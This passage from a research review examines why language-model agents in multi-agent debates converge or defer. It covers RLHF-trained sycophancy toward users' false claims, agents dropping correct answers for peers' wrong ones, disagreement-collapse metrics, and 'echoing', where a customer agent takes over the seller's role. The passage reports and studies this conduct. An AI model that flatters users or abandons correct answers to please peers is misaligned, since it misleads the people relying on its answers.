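These turns show that small differences in wording can change a count based on first sentences. In the argument about negative harmony, Coder 1 began its second sentence with "However", so the turn would not have counted as pushback under the method for research discussions. Coder 1 held the same view in its next turn, but that turn would have counted because "however" came after a semicolon in the first sentence. The method would also have missed Coder 2's "I agree" in the other discussion.

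Kim and Mitchell compared the coders' behaviour with moves that earlier research had described in human discussions. Like people, the coders restated their positions, softened their language, went back to the definitions, contrasted the two views and sometimes repeated themselves without adding anything. They did not ask for clarification, question the other coder's evidence, use analogies or sarcasm, tell personal stories, or complain.

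The comparison shows which moves occurred, but not how often. The human data came from published studies, some about online forums, where sarcasm is more likely than between two colleagues labelling abstracts. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model, and was old by late 2026. The model's lack of questions is more informative than its lack of sarcasm, because people doing coding work ordinarily ask each other what they mean.

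After the discussions, both coders labelled the whole dataset again with the transcript and any new rule they had agreed on in the prompt. Accuracy was higher for labels that had led to longer discussions and for those where the coders had resolved a smaller share of their conflicts. Kim and Mitchell suggest that arguing over borderline cases clarified what each label covered. But accuracy was also higher where fewer conflicts had ended in the correct answer, which is surprising if the arguments themselves had improved accuracy. These are correlations, and the kind of label could have affected both the length of the argument and the accuracy. The researchers also noticed a few cases in which one coder quickly accepted the other's reading and both ended up with the wrong label.

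### Agents that take over the other side's part

An agent can go beyond agreeing with its partner and begin to speak as if it were the partner. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) uses "echoing" for cases where an agent abandons its role and adopts the other party's language or aims. The researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents in four settings. In three of them, a customer agent dealt with a seller agent over hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies, and each had its own private goals. The fourth was a medical consultation.

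In one conversation, the hotel agent offered a late checkout that would bring the price to $160 a night. The customer agent answered, "Excellent! I've saved that offer for you," then read the booking details back to the hotel and asked whether it could help with anything else. The turn opens with an ordinary agreement token but continues as if the customer were the receptionist. The hotel agent confirmed the booking without questioning this. The sample instructions for customer agents set a limit of $150 a night, so this customer may also have gone over budget.

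The customer agent in this example may have mistakenly started talking to its client instead of copying the hotel, so "echoing" may not be quite the right word. The agent was booking on behalf of a person, and its turn would make sense as an assistant's report to that person.

The role reversal was clearer in a car sale. The seller wanted $35,500 for a car and another $500 for a backup camera. The customer agent replied that it could "include the backup camera for you" and offered a total of $35,000. The seller said "Perfect!" and started on the paperwork, so the confusion saved the customer $1,000.

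Across models, echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had rates of 64–73% in the three kinds of sale, and GPT-5 had rates of 2–10%. For some models, the rate varied greatly by setting. GPT-4o's was 17% in supply purchases and 58% in car sales. Models that reasoned before responding had a slightly lower average rate than those that didn't (32.8% against 37.7%). Echoing first appeared at about the eighth turn. Requiring each reply to state the agent's role reduced the rate to about 9% in the GPT and Claude models tested this way.

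These figures depend on which model judges the conversations. GPT-4o identified the cases, and it agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150 conversations. But when GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 judged the same set of conversations in a separate comparison, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% and GPT-4.1 found it in 46%. The large differences between the tested models are more reliable than any single percentage.

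Echoing differs from peer adoption because it can happen without either agent taking an answer from the other. It isn't aligning either, because a customer who starts selling is no longer going along with the activity of buying, even if the turn opens with an agreeable word. About 93% of all conversations still ended in a completed transaction, so a record of completed deals would not have revealed the echoing.

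### How the openings compare with human tokens

Most of these openings resemble something that people do, but none of the matches is exact.

| Opening in a model's turn | Nearest human practice | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| "Building on Collaborator 1's point" | Aligning with the activity | The prompt may have asked for it |
| "Excellent point" | Praise such as "oh wow", which affiliates | The other agent has finished, so praise can't affect the rest of its turn |
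| "I understand your perspective, but" | "Yeah, but" before a dispreferred response | The text has no hesitation or tone of voice to signal reluctance |
| "After considering Coder 1's perspective" | "Oh", for a change in what the speaker knows | The agent may not have changed its view at all |
| "Perfect!" | "Okay", to accept and move on | The agent may be accepting a turn that makes no sense from the other party |

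The closest match is with "yeah, but". The coders acknowledged a view, then disagreed and gave reasons, as people often do.

The match with "oh" is much weaker. "After considering" and "upon reevaluating" present the turn as the result of reflection, but the coders used such phrases both when they flipped and when they didn't. A reader can tell whether an agent changed its mind from its answers.

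Paraphrase is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues counted an opening that restated the previous speaker's claim as deferential, whereas Clark and Schaefer treated a paraphrase as a demonstration of understanding, and the same turn can be both. A model's paraphrase is probably weaker evidence of understanding than a human listener's, though, because the model has the other speaker's exact words in its input and doesn't need to remember them. A model can also restate an argument accurately without checking whether it is right.

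Between people, a reply without a question suggests that no objection is coming. A reader can't infer this from Kim and Mitchell's discussions, because their coders never asked such questions, even when they disagreed. The coders had three rounds and a label to defend, which left little room for asking. Agents do ask questions under other instructions. Chen and colleagues told their PhD student agents that they could ask basic questions, and in the first round of a session on causal reasoning, one wrote that it was confused about how anyone checks causal assumptions against real data.

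## The view that models defer because training made them agreeable

On this view, models converge because the people who rate chatbot replies tend to favour those that agree with the user, and training on these ratings gives the model a tendency to agree. In a debate, the other agents' answers appear where a user's message normally would, so the model tends to agree with them too. Researchers have good evidence for this account of how models come to agree with users, but much less evidence that the tendency extends to other agents.

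### How ratings can reward agreement

Developers start with a base model trained only to predict text. They fine-tune it on examples of good replies, and often continue with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each reply a score. They then adjust the fine-tuned model to produce high-scoring replies more often.

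Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and one reply agrees while another explains that the capital is Canberra. A rater may choose the first because it seems more supportive, or because the rater shares the false belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze what happens when raters favor agreement. They cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

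In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model gives reply *y* to prompt *x* with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability before RLHF, *r* is the reward model's score, $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes for high scores, and $Z_x(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time before RLHF, and every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction. In the usual scoring model, a one-point gap means raters choose the agreeing reply about 73% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, which raises the probability from 20% to 40%. With $\beta = 2$, the probability reaches 65%. But in this idealised version, RLHF only reweights replies the model could already give, so a model that never agreed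 with the claim would not start.

Shapira and colleagues tested the idea by adding a user's mistaken suggestion, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased agreement with the user's mistake on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and reduced it on the others.

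The reward models therefore scored the correction higher on most prompts, and RLHF could make a model more truthful on those prompts but more agreeable on a large minority. Across all prompts, a model trained with RLHF agreed with mistaken users more often than the corresponding model trained without it.

Developers also have a commercial reason not to correct the habit. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, and that people trusted sycophantic models more. Developers who train on such users' approval reinforce the habit.

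### From users to other agents

All of this evidence concerns models responding to people. A model that has learned to go along with claims in a user's message may do the same when the software puts another agent's answer there. This is plausible but needs its own evidence, because a peer's worked solution differs from a user's stated belief and may deserve more weight.

Researchers who take this view describe different symptoms. Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, use "sycophancy" for agents that reinforce each other's responses instead of engaging critically, and conclude that it increases the number of rounds needed for consensus, although one would expect agreeable agents to need fewer. Sycophancy may add rounds because two agents writing at the same time can each adopt the other's answer and still disagree.

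### The disagreement collapse rate

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to measure sycophancy between agents. Its debaters ran on Qwen3-32B, with step-by-step thinking mode off, and Llama 3.3 70B. Groups of two or three debated for five rounds, with or without a judge. The questions were 1,000 items from MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the validation set of CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The debaters' prompts followed those of Du and colleagues and limited each explanation to 100 words.

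At any point, the agents may all agree on the right answer (positive agreement, *PA*) or on the same wrong one (negative agreement, *NA*). If they disagree, at least one of them may have the right answer (positive disagreement, *PD*) or none may (negative disagreement, *ND*). The disagreement collapse rate covers only questions that start in positive disagreement, and is the share of these that fail to end in positive agreement:

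$$\text{DCR} = \frac{|(NA_{\text{final}} \cup ND_{\text{final}} \cup PD_{\text{final}}) \cap PD_0|}{|PD_0|}.$$

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, one of two agents starts with the right answer to each. After five rounds, both agents are right on 40 questions, both give the same wrong answer on 25, and they give different wrong answers on 5. On the other 30, only one agent is right. The collapse rate is (25 + 5 + 30)/100, or 60%, although both agents are wrong on only 30 questions.

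The table gives results for some of the groups that debated without a judge. The single-agent figure is for the best model in each group, and all figures are percentages.

| Debaters | Test | Single agent | After debate | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | CommonsenseQA | 85.50 | 83.62 | 81.71 |
| Two Llama | CommonsenseQA | 85.01 | 83.70 | 86.36 |
| Qwen and Llama | CommonsenseQA | 85.50 | 81.00 | 80.41 |
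| Three Qwen | CommonsenseQA | 85.50 | 85.59 | 43.36 |
| Two Qwen | MMLU Pro | 66.46 | 66.60 | 62.67 |
| Two Llama | MMLU Pro | 62.90 | 62.00 | 62.14 |
| Three Qwen | MMLU Pro | 66.46 | 72.10 | 31.66 |

The highest rate, 86.36%, means that when one of two Llama agents started with the right answer to a CommonsenseQA question, the pair ended up agreeing on it only about one time in seven. Lasting disagreement also counts as collapse, so the rate would be just as high if neither agent ever changed its answer. Stubborn and deferential agents can therefore get the same score, so the rate alone is a poor measure of sycophancy. This pair's accuracy was only 1.3 points below a single agent's.

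Adding a judge cut the rate for the Qwen pair on CommonsenseQA from 81.71% to 41.27%. Part of that drop follows from the definition of the rate, because a judge always picks one answer, so no question can end in disagreement. When one of two debaters is right, a judge choosing at random would have a rate of 50%.

Yao and colleagues conclude that sycophancy lowers accuracy below that of a single agent. Their results support this for most pairs without a judge, but groups of three without a judge beat the single agent in six of eight comparisons. A majority vote without discussion might have improved accuracy at least as much.

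### Scoring sycophancy

Yao and colleagues compared how sycophantic debaters were with how often they abandoned right answers during disagreements. To measure sycophancy, they had GPT-5-mini read the discussions and score each debater from 0 for independent reasoning to 100 for only echoing the others. Across the CommonsenseQA settings, the two measures had a correlation of 0.902.

However, the two measures overlap. GPT-5-mini's instructions defined sycophancy partly as changing a response to match other agents without independent reasoning. An agent that drops a right answer for a peer's wrong one is therefore likely to score high on both measures. The 100-word limit also left debaters little space to show independent reasoning, even if they had reworked the problem.

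An agent could also score high because it switched to a peer's correct answer. The scoring instructions did not ask whether the new answer was correct, so an agent that adopted a right answer with a brief explanation might look equally sycophantic. It would help to know how strongly the scores correlate with abandoning wrong answers. If that correlation were just as high, the score would be measuring willingness to change answers, which is also necessary for a useful debate.

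### Making debaters more or less agreeable

A more direct test is to change how agreeable the agents are and see whether accuracy changes. Yao and colleagues wrote eight system prompts to do this. Level 1, the "troublemaker", tells an agent to put accuracy first even if it means disagreeing. Level 8, the "peacemaker", begins "You are a sycophantic assistant" and tells the agent to please the others even at the cost of accuracy. Including the option of no persona, each agent had nine settings, which gives 81 combinations for the mixed pair and 45 for a pair using the same model.

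On CommonsenseQA, the mixed pair's accuracy ranged from 78.95% to 82.06%, compared with 81.00% when neither agent had a persona. Two troublemakers scored highest, but only about one point above the pair without personas. The Qwen pair's accuracy ranged from 81.98% to 83.87% and was lowest with two peacemakers. A single Qwen agent scored 85.50%, higher than every combination in both pairs.

If agreeableness were the main problem in these debates, telling both agents to resist should have helped more. A defender of the sycophancy account could reply that a sentence in a prompt may not undo a habit from training. That is fair, but it also means the experiment measures how well the prompts work as much as it measures the effect of sycophancy.

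The range is also small partly because few questions were in dispute. In the same-model pairs on MMLU Pro, roughly 10% of questions started in positive disagreement and failed to end in positive agreement. The collapse rate was about 62%, so only about 16% of questions can have started in positive disagreement. Personas had their largest effect on the mixed pair's MMLU Pro answers, where the best and worst persona combinations differed by 5.9 points. If a similar share of the mixed pair's questions were in dispute, that gap would equal more than a third of them. The share was probably higher for two different models, but personas may still have had a considerable effect on the disputed questions.

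### Groups that did worse after debating

Wynn and colleagues used smaller models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). They formed ten groups of three, some using copies of a single model and others mixing models. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests: CommonsenseQA, MMLU (an easier predecessor of MMLU Pro) and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Each debate had two rounds of revision, and they repeated each run with five random seeds.

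The table shows the percentage accuracy of five of the groups, first for a majority vote on their initial answers and then after debate.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
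| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons across the ten groups. It fell for every group on CommonsenseQA and for seven on MMLU, but rose for six on GSM8K. Many of the changes are smaller than the uncertainty, which is typically about two points either way. The large losses are in groups with at least one of the two weaker models, though some groups with a majority of GPT-4o-mini agents also had small losses.

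Among agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and these harmful changes were more common in the second round of revision than in the first. The counts partly depend on the agents' initial accuracy, since a group that is right 90% of the time has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, but that can't explain why accuracy fell.

Simple copying can't fully explain the drop in accuracy either. On MMLU, a single Mistral agent got 34.0%, while three Mistral agents fell to 24.4%, about the same as guessing among four options. If the agents had copied one another regardless of who was right, their average accuracy should have stayed near 34%. Either the wrong answers were more persuasive than the right ones or the agents made new mistakes while revising. Agreeableness explains why agents would change their answers, but not why they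 would move mainly toward wrong ones.

Agents with no peer on their side made harmful flips more often. This fits the sycophancy account, since an agreeable model would be most likely to give in when it faces the most disagreement. It also fits sensible reasoning, because two opposing answers are better evidence of a mistake than one. The effect varied greatly by model and task. On maths problems, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral were both far less likely than Llama to make harmful flips, even though GPT-4o-mini was the strongest of the three models and Mistral the weakest.

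*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) also objects that neither Yao and colleagues nor Wynn and colleagues included a control in which the prompt had the form of a debate but the peers' messages had no meaningful content. Without this control, some of the flips may be due to the request for an updated answer, since models sometimes change their answers when asked to reconsider with no peers present.

### Promising a payoff for right answers

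Wynn and colleagues also tried to counter sycophancy directly. They drew on studies of political surveys in which people's factual answers showed less partisan bias when researchers offered money for correct ones. They told each agent in a new prompt that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that its goal was to maximise the total, though no payment took place. They also dropped the phrase "additional advice" from the debate prompt, a change one might have expected to reduce deference further.

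The prompt did not significantly reduce harmful flips, no matter how many peers agreed with the agent. In many cases, harmful flips became more common.

This result counts against one version of the sycophancy account, in which agents have a better answer available but set it aside to be agreeable. Partisans who answer more accurately when paid to do so presumably had a better answer available and had been giving another out of loyalty. If agents were doing something similar, a clear instruction to maximise correctness should have brought back some of their better answers.

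But training may instead have led models to give too much weight to other parties' claims when working out what is true. An agent with that bias would switch to a peer's answer because it rated that answer as more likely to be correct, so a reward for correctness would not discourage the switch. The same result would also follow if the peers' arguments were convincing, or if the payoff prompt had little effect on these models in general. Wynn and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism, including sycophancy, can fully explain the failures.

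### Warning agents about agreeable peers

A group can also converge because several members defer to the same user. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Too Polite to Disagree*, using six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A user endorsed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and each model replied with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". The models then read one another's verdicts and answered again, for five rounds in all.

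The researchers used three measures of sycophancy:

- The agreement rate is the share of all questions on which a model endorses the user's wrong answer.
- Stance-change sycophancy covers only questions on which the model, when asked neutrally, gave a different answer from the user's. It is the share of these on which the model endorses the user anyway.
- Confident sycophancy covers the same questions but averages the probability that the model assigns to "correct".

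Suppose a model's neutral answer differs from the user's on 80 of 100 questions. It endorses the user's answer on 20 of those 80 and on 15 of the other 20. Its agreement rate is 35%, but its stance-change sycophancy is 25% (20 of 80). The second figure measures deference better because it excludes questions on which the model would have made the same mistake alone.

In the main experiment, Kasprova and colleagues gave each model labels rating its peers from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", based on earlier tests. Without labels, the models' accuracy fell over the rounds. When the labels were based on how each model had behaved alone, the majority's final accuracy was 10.5 percentage points higher than without labels. The gain was 14 points on 15 new subjects. Kasprova and colleagues report that sycophancy after discussion fell by 8.8% for the group, and that the 3-billion-parameter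 Llama model changed most, with its accuracy rising by 22.0% and its sycophancy falling by 21.6%.

The fall in accuracy without labels supports the view that deference to a user can spread through a group. The gain from labels is harder to interpret. The user was wrong every time, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%. The explanation of the labels also mentioned the user's "incorrect stance" more than once, which may have revealed the answer. Random labels generally reduced sycophancy too, though by less than the real ones, so the wording probably accounts for part of the gain. Trials in which the user was right would show whether the labels made models better at recognizing errors or only more likely to disagree.

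These measures concern agreement with a user, and the researchers say they did not set out to measure conformity to peers. The study therefore gives more support to the claim that training makes models agreeable to users than to the claim that this tendency carries over to other agents.

### How far the results carry to newer models

Wynn and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, as did Kasprova and colleagues. Yao and colleagues tested two larger models, but these were also well behind the leading models by late 2026. The percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems, and size alone is a poor guide to how those systems would behave. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which sycophancy increased with scale, but among the six models in *Too Polite to Disagree*, the largest hardly ever endorsed the user's mistake when asked alone, and the second largest did so most often.

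In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in to a majority ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for a Llama model, with 25% for a Gemma model and 39% for Qwen3.6-27B. The conditions differed somewhat between models, so these figures don't strictly rank them, but the range is too wide for "trained to be agreeable" to describe chat models as a class. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, and found at least as many flips from wrong to right as from right to wrong in all eight combinations of model and test. Most of those results are too uncertain to rule out an even split, but they don't repeat the pattern that Wynn and colleagues found in smaller models.

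### Base models give way too

If training on approval causes deference, base models should show less of it. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested this by comparing base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families with the assistant versions made from them. Each pair faced multiple-choice questions that both versions answered correctly and confidently without peers. The researchers then added scripted messages from three other models, all arguing for the same wrong answer, and presented them in three ways.

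In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the base model deferred to its peers at least as often as the assistant version did. In the other two, both with Mistral models, the assistant version deferred more often. In one Qwen comparison, where the peers' messages appeared as the model's own earlier turns, the base model deferred 92.0% of the time and the assistant version 37.9%. When the messages came from named peers in a user's message, both Qwen versions deferred on 4.8% of questions.

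This is the strongest evidence against the idea that models defer to their peers because of approval training. A base model has learned to continue text, and when three speakers in a row have given the same answer, that answer is a likely continuation. Later training seems to have reduced deference more often than it increased it.

The result doesn't contradict Shapira and colleagues, who compared models before and after RLHF alone. Turning a base model into an assistant also involves fine-tuning on example replies. That stage could reduce deference, and RLHF could then bring some of it back. Comparing only the base model and the finished assistant would not show this.

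The test was also very different from an ordinary debate because the peers were scripted and unanimous, and the prompt ended with "The correct answer is (", which left the model no room to reason before choosing a letter. Kumarappan and Mujoo mainly measured which answer the model favored from activity inside the network, not from a written reply. Their experiment is therefore evidence about why models change their answers, but not about why they write "excellent point" first. Approval training could still explain much of that politeness, even if models already tended to adopt a peer's answer before it.

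## The view that the rules of the exchange produce agreement

Whether a model follows its peers can depend on how their messages reach it, as it did for one of the Qwen base models in Kumarappan and Mujoo's test. The deferential collaborators in the leader-led research discussions were also prompted to build on others' ideas.

Researchers who take this view argue that a group's instructions, the answers its members read, and what they know about one another can be enough to produce agreement. If they are right, developers can reduce premature consensus without retraining a model.

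### What the agents are asked to reach

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, analyse debate as a game. Two debaters, A and B, disagree on a yes-or-no question, and a judge decides after reading their messages. In consensus-seeking debate, both have the same payoff, which is the probability that they end up with the same answer:

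$$u_A = u_B = P(Y_A = Y_B).$$

The truth does not enter into this payoff. The debaters can raise it by dropping the points on which they differ, which leaves only what both accept. Let $X_0$ be their first answers, $M$ all their messages and $\Phi(M)$ the part that both accept. The lowest error rate *R* that a judge can achieve then satisfies

$$R(X_0, \Phi(M)) \geq R(X_0, M).$$

Removing messages can't help an ideal judge, who could have ignored them anyway, and it does harm if the missing messages would have changed the verdict. In the jacket example, agent A's calculation of 20% of £40 was the only thing the other agents did not share, so this kind of filter would remove it.

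In competitive debate, each debater's reward is the probability that the judge picks its side, so a falsehood gets the same reward as an equally persuasive truth. In the worst case, the messages carry no information about the answer, and an ideal judge does no better than with the first answers alone. A real judge may do worse because the debaters can mislead it.

The inequality shows that losing informative disagreements is harmful, but the argument only assumes that agents filter them out when asked to agree. Chen, Niu and colleagues also classify the original debate loop as consensus-seeking, although its prompts tell agents to update their answers and don't tell them to reach agreement. They rank competitive debate by its worst stable outcome and the other protocols by their best, though they accept that competitive debate can be informative, as earlier studies found. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026),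 a benchmark of debate methods, describes adversarial debate as a remedy for groupthink.

### A protocol that asks for information

Chen, Niu and colleagues propose a third kind of debate, in which a message's payoff is how much it reduces uncertainty about the right answer. In practice, the two agents first answer separately, and the process stops if they agree. Otherwise, each defends its own answer but is also prompted to look for decisive errors on both sides and accept the other's valid points. Each agent must quote its evidence, name a possible flaw in its own argument and state its confidence. Software checks the quotations word for word, and a judge decides.

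The agents receive no actual payoff in any of the three protocols, so the "incentives" are instructions in a prompt. Such instructions don't always work as intended, as happened when Wynn and colleagues promised a payoff for correct answers.

The main test was to decide whether a response from GPT-4 contained an error. The table shows average scores over ten runs. The first model named in each pair also acted as judge.

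| Debaters | Better single agent | Consensus-seeking | Competitive | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 82.1 | 62.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 82.4 | 71.0 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 76.9 | 42.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 77.2 | 60.8 | 79.8 |

When two agents were about equally good, consensus-seeking debate did slightly better than the better agent alone. When GPT-4o-mini debated the much weaker Mistral Small, it lost four points. Chen, Niu and colleagues found that the stronger agent in such unequal pairs gave up correct judgments, and that the group settled disputed cases largely without regard to which answer was right. This fits their view that the rules of the exchange produce agreement, but an agreeable model would behave the same way.

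The collaborative protocol's lead over consensus-seeking debate is small, and the scoring makes it hard to interpret. The score, F2, gives more weight to catching errors than to avoiding false alarms. About 62% of the responses contained an error, so a program that always answered "error" would score about 89, higher than every protocol in the table. Some of the lead may therefore come from reporting errors more often. For a separate set of runs, the researchers also gave F1 scores, which weight catching errors and avoiding false alarms equally. On F1, the protocols were within a quarter of a point of each other for GPT-4o-mini and Llama, but the collaborative one still led by two to three points when either model debated Mistral Small.

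The collaborative protocol scored slightly below a single agent when both debaters were copies of GPT-4o-mini. This limits the protocol's use, since most debate designs run on one model.

### Requiring consensus or taking a vote

The rule for ending a discussion also affects what agents have to agree on. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven such rules in groups of three Llama 3 8B agents with different expert personas. Under the three consensus rules, the agents worked toward one shared answer and indicated whether they agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended when enough of them agreed. Under the four voting rules, several answers stayed open until the agents voted.

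| Test | Single agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (specialist knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The single agent reasoned step by step, and the voting averages exclude approval voting. Consensus did somewhat better than voting on the three knowledge tests, although the gaps on MMLU and GPQA are no larger than the variation between runs. Voting did far better on two of the three reasoning tests. On the murder mysteries, a group that had to reach consensus did no better than one agent. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that voting lets agents explore several lines of reasoning, while the repeated checks in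 consensus catch factual errors.

Consensus groups took 1.42 rounds on average to decide, so more than half of them finished in the first round. Voting groups took 3.38 rounds, but they had to discuss for three rounds before they could vote, so the difference mostly reflects the set-up. On StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall slightly as the researchers increased the number of rounds before a vote from one to ten.

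Approval voting, which lets each agent vote for any number of answers, is the clearest example of a rule affecting the outcome. The agents often voted for every answer, and 59% of these discussions ended without a decision. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute this to the agents' agreeableness, but the same model usually reached a decision when each agent had only one vote. Training may have made the agents agreeable, but the voting rule determined whether this prevented a decision.

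Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, warn that if agents agree out of sycophancy, or because one of them dominates, rewarding consensus makes the problem worse. They propose a way to detect a sudden collapse of disagreement when there is no answer key. Agents state their positions on a five-point scale, and $\sigma_t$ is the spread (standard deviation) of those positions in round *t*. The measure compares the largest fall in a single round with the total fall:

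$$\frac{\max_t(\sigma_{t-1}-\sigma_t)}{\sigma_1-\sigma_T}.$$

If the spread falls from 1.6 to 1.5, then to 0.3, then to 0.2, one round accounts for 1.2 of the total fall of 1.4, so the ratio is 0.86. Three equal steps would give 0.33. The ratio isn't useful for a debate with only one revision, because any convergence gives a value of 1. A decisive argument can also produce a high ratio, so a high ratio is a reason to read the transcript but doesn't prove that agreement came too early.

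### How a repeated answer gains weight

An early theoretical account of majority influence comes from Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*. They suppose that a model's answer depends on an underlying idea, or "latent concept", such as a particular way of reading the question. If $\theta$ is a concept, *x* the question, $\phi_i$ agent *i*'s parameters and $z_j^t$ agent *j*'s response in round *t*, the probability of agent *i*'s next response is proportional to

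$$\sum_\theta P(z_i^{t+1}\mid\theta,\phi_i)\,P(x\mid\theta,\phi_i)\,P(\theta\mid\phi_i)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j^t\mid\theta,\phi_i).$$

The terms before the product describe what the agent would write if its input contained no earlier answers. The product, which Estornell and Liu call the "skew", shifts weight toward concepts that fit the answers already given.

Suppose agent A, after reading the jacket question, favours "the second percentage applies to the lower price" over "the percentages cancel" by 4 to 1, and each answer is three times as likely under the concept it fits as under the other. A's own answer of £48 raises the odds to 12 to 1. Two answers of £50 reduce them to 12 to 9, so A still favours the right concept. A third answer of £50 makes them 12 to 27, and A now favours the wrong one, though no agent has offered a new reason.

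The product treats each answer as separate evidence once the concept is fixed. That would be reasonable for peers who had worked independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the third answer of £50 should count for less. Estornell and Liu show that the chance of another round changing the leading concept approaches zero as the number of identical agents grows, and that a repeated answer eventually outweighs the question itself. Both results describe what happens as numbers increase without limit, so they don't establish how strong the effect is among three agents.

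To test how the number of agents giving an answer affects a model, Estornell and Liu picked a random answer to each question, had some of 11 agents argue for it while the rest gave another, and showed the model all 11 responses. GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral all became more likely to give the chosen answer as more agents gave it. Because the answer was random, the effect can't come from the majority usually being right on these questions, though the models might still have treated the number of agents behind an answer as a sign of its reliability.

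The effect weakened when the software passed on only the five most different responses. This supports the view that the rules matter, because the model was the same and only the responses it read had changed. In full debates, Estornell and Liu combined this step with two others, keeping the most relevant responses and having a model correct errors in them. Six GPT-3.5 agents then scored 79% on MMLU, up from 74% in ordinary debate, but the corrections could account for some of the gain.

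### A threshold for shared bias

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows a model from the physics of magnets, in which many small particles influence their neighbours until they line up. For a choice between two options, *m* is the group's average position, from −1 if every agent picks one option to +1 if every agent picks the other. Its value in the next round is roughly

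$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left[\frac{\lambda\rho N m_t + h \pm \gamma/2}{T}\right] + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is conformity (how strongly an agent follows the others), *N* is the number of agents, and $\rho$ is the share of the others whose answers each agent reads. *h* is the agents' pull toward the right answer, and $\gamma$ is their bias toward one option. *T* is the sampling temperature, and raising it makes the choice of each token more random. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

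A small lead tends to grow once $\lambda\rho N/T$ exceeds about 1. If six of ten agents choose option O, *m* starts at 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.2$, $T = 1$, no bias or noise, and every agent reading all the others, the ratio is 2, and *m* rises to 0.94 after four rounds, which is close to unanimity. If equally conformist agents each read only 40% of the others, the ratio is 0.8 and *m* falls to 0.08, also after four rounds. The change at the threshold is gradual in the small groups used for debate, though it would be abrupt in a very large group.

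Okawa tested the predictions on 11 models from five families. The agents chose between two neutral symbols, or decided whether a man or a woman should do a set of tasks. They read only a list of the others' choices and replied with their own, so they exchanged no arguments. Okawa varied the temperature and made one symbol more likely by adjusting the token probabilities. At low temperatures, even a weak bias led to near-unanimity within a few rounds, but higher temperatures or fewer links between agents weakened the effect.

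However, ten copies of a model that slightly favours one symbol will agree at a very low temperature even if they never read one another, because each will choose that symbol almost every time. In the formula, *m* approaches 1 as *T* falls, even when $\lambda$ is zero. A bias that grows from one round to the next is better evidence of influence. Okawa found such a bias when ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents recommended how to invest $10,000. At low temperatures, their initial preference for American assets became a shared bias within one or two rounds.

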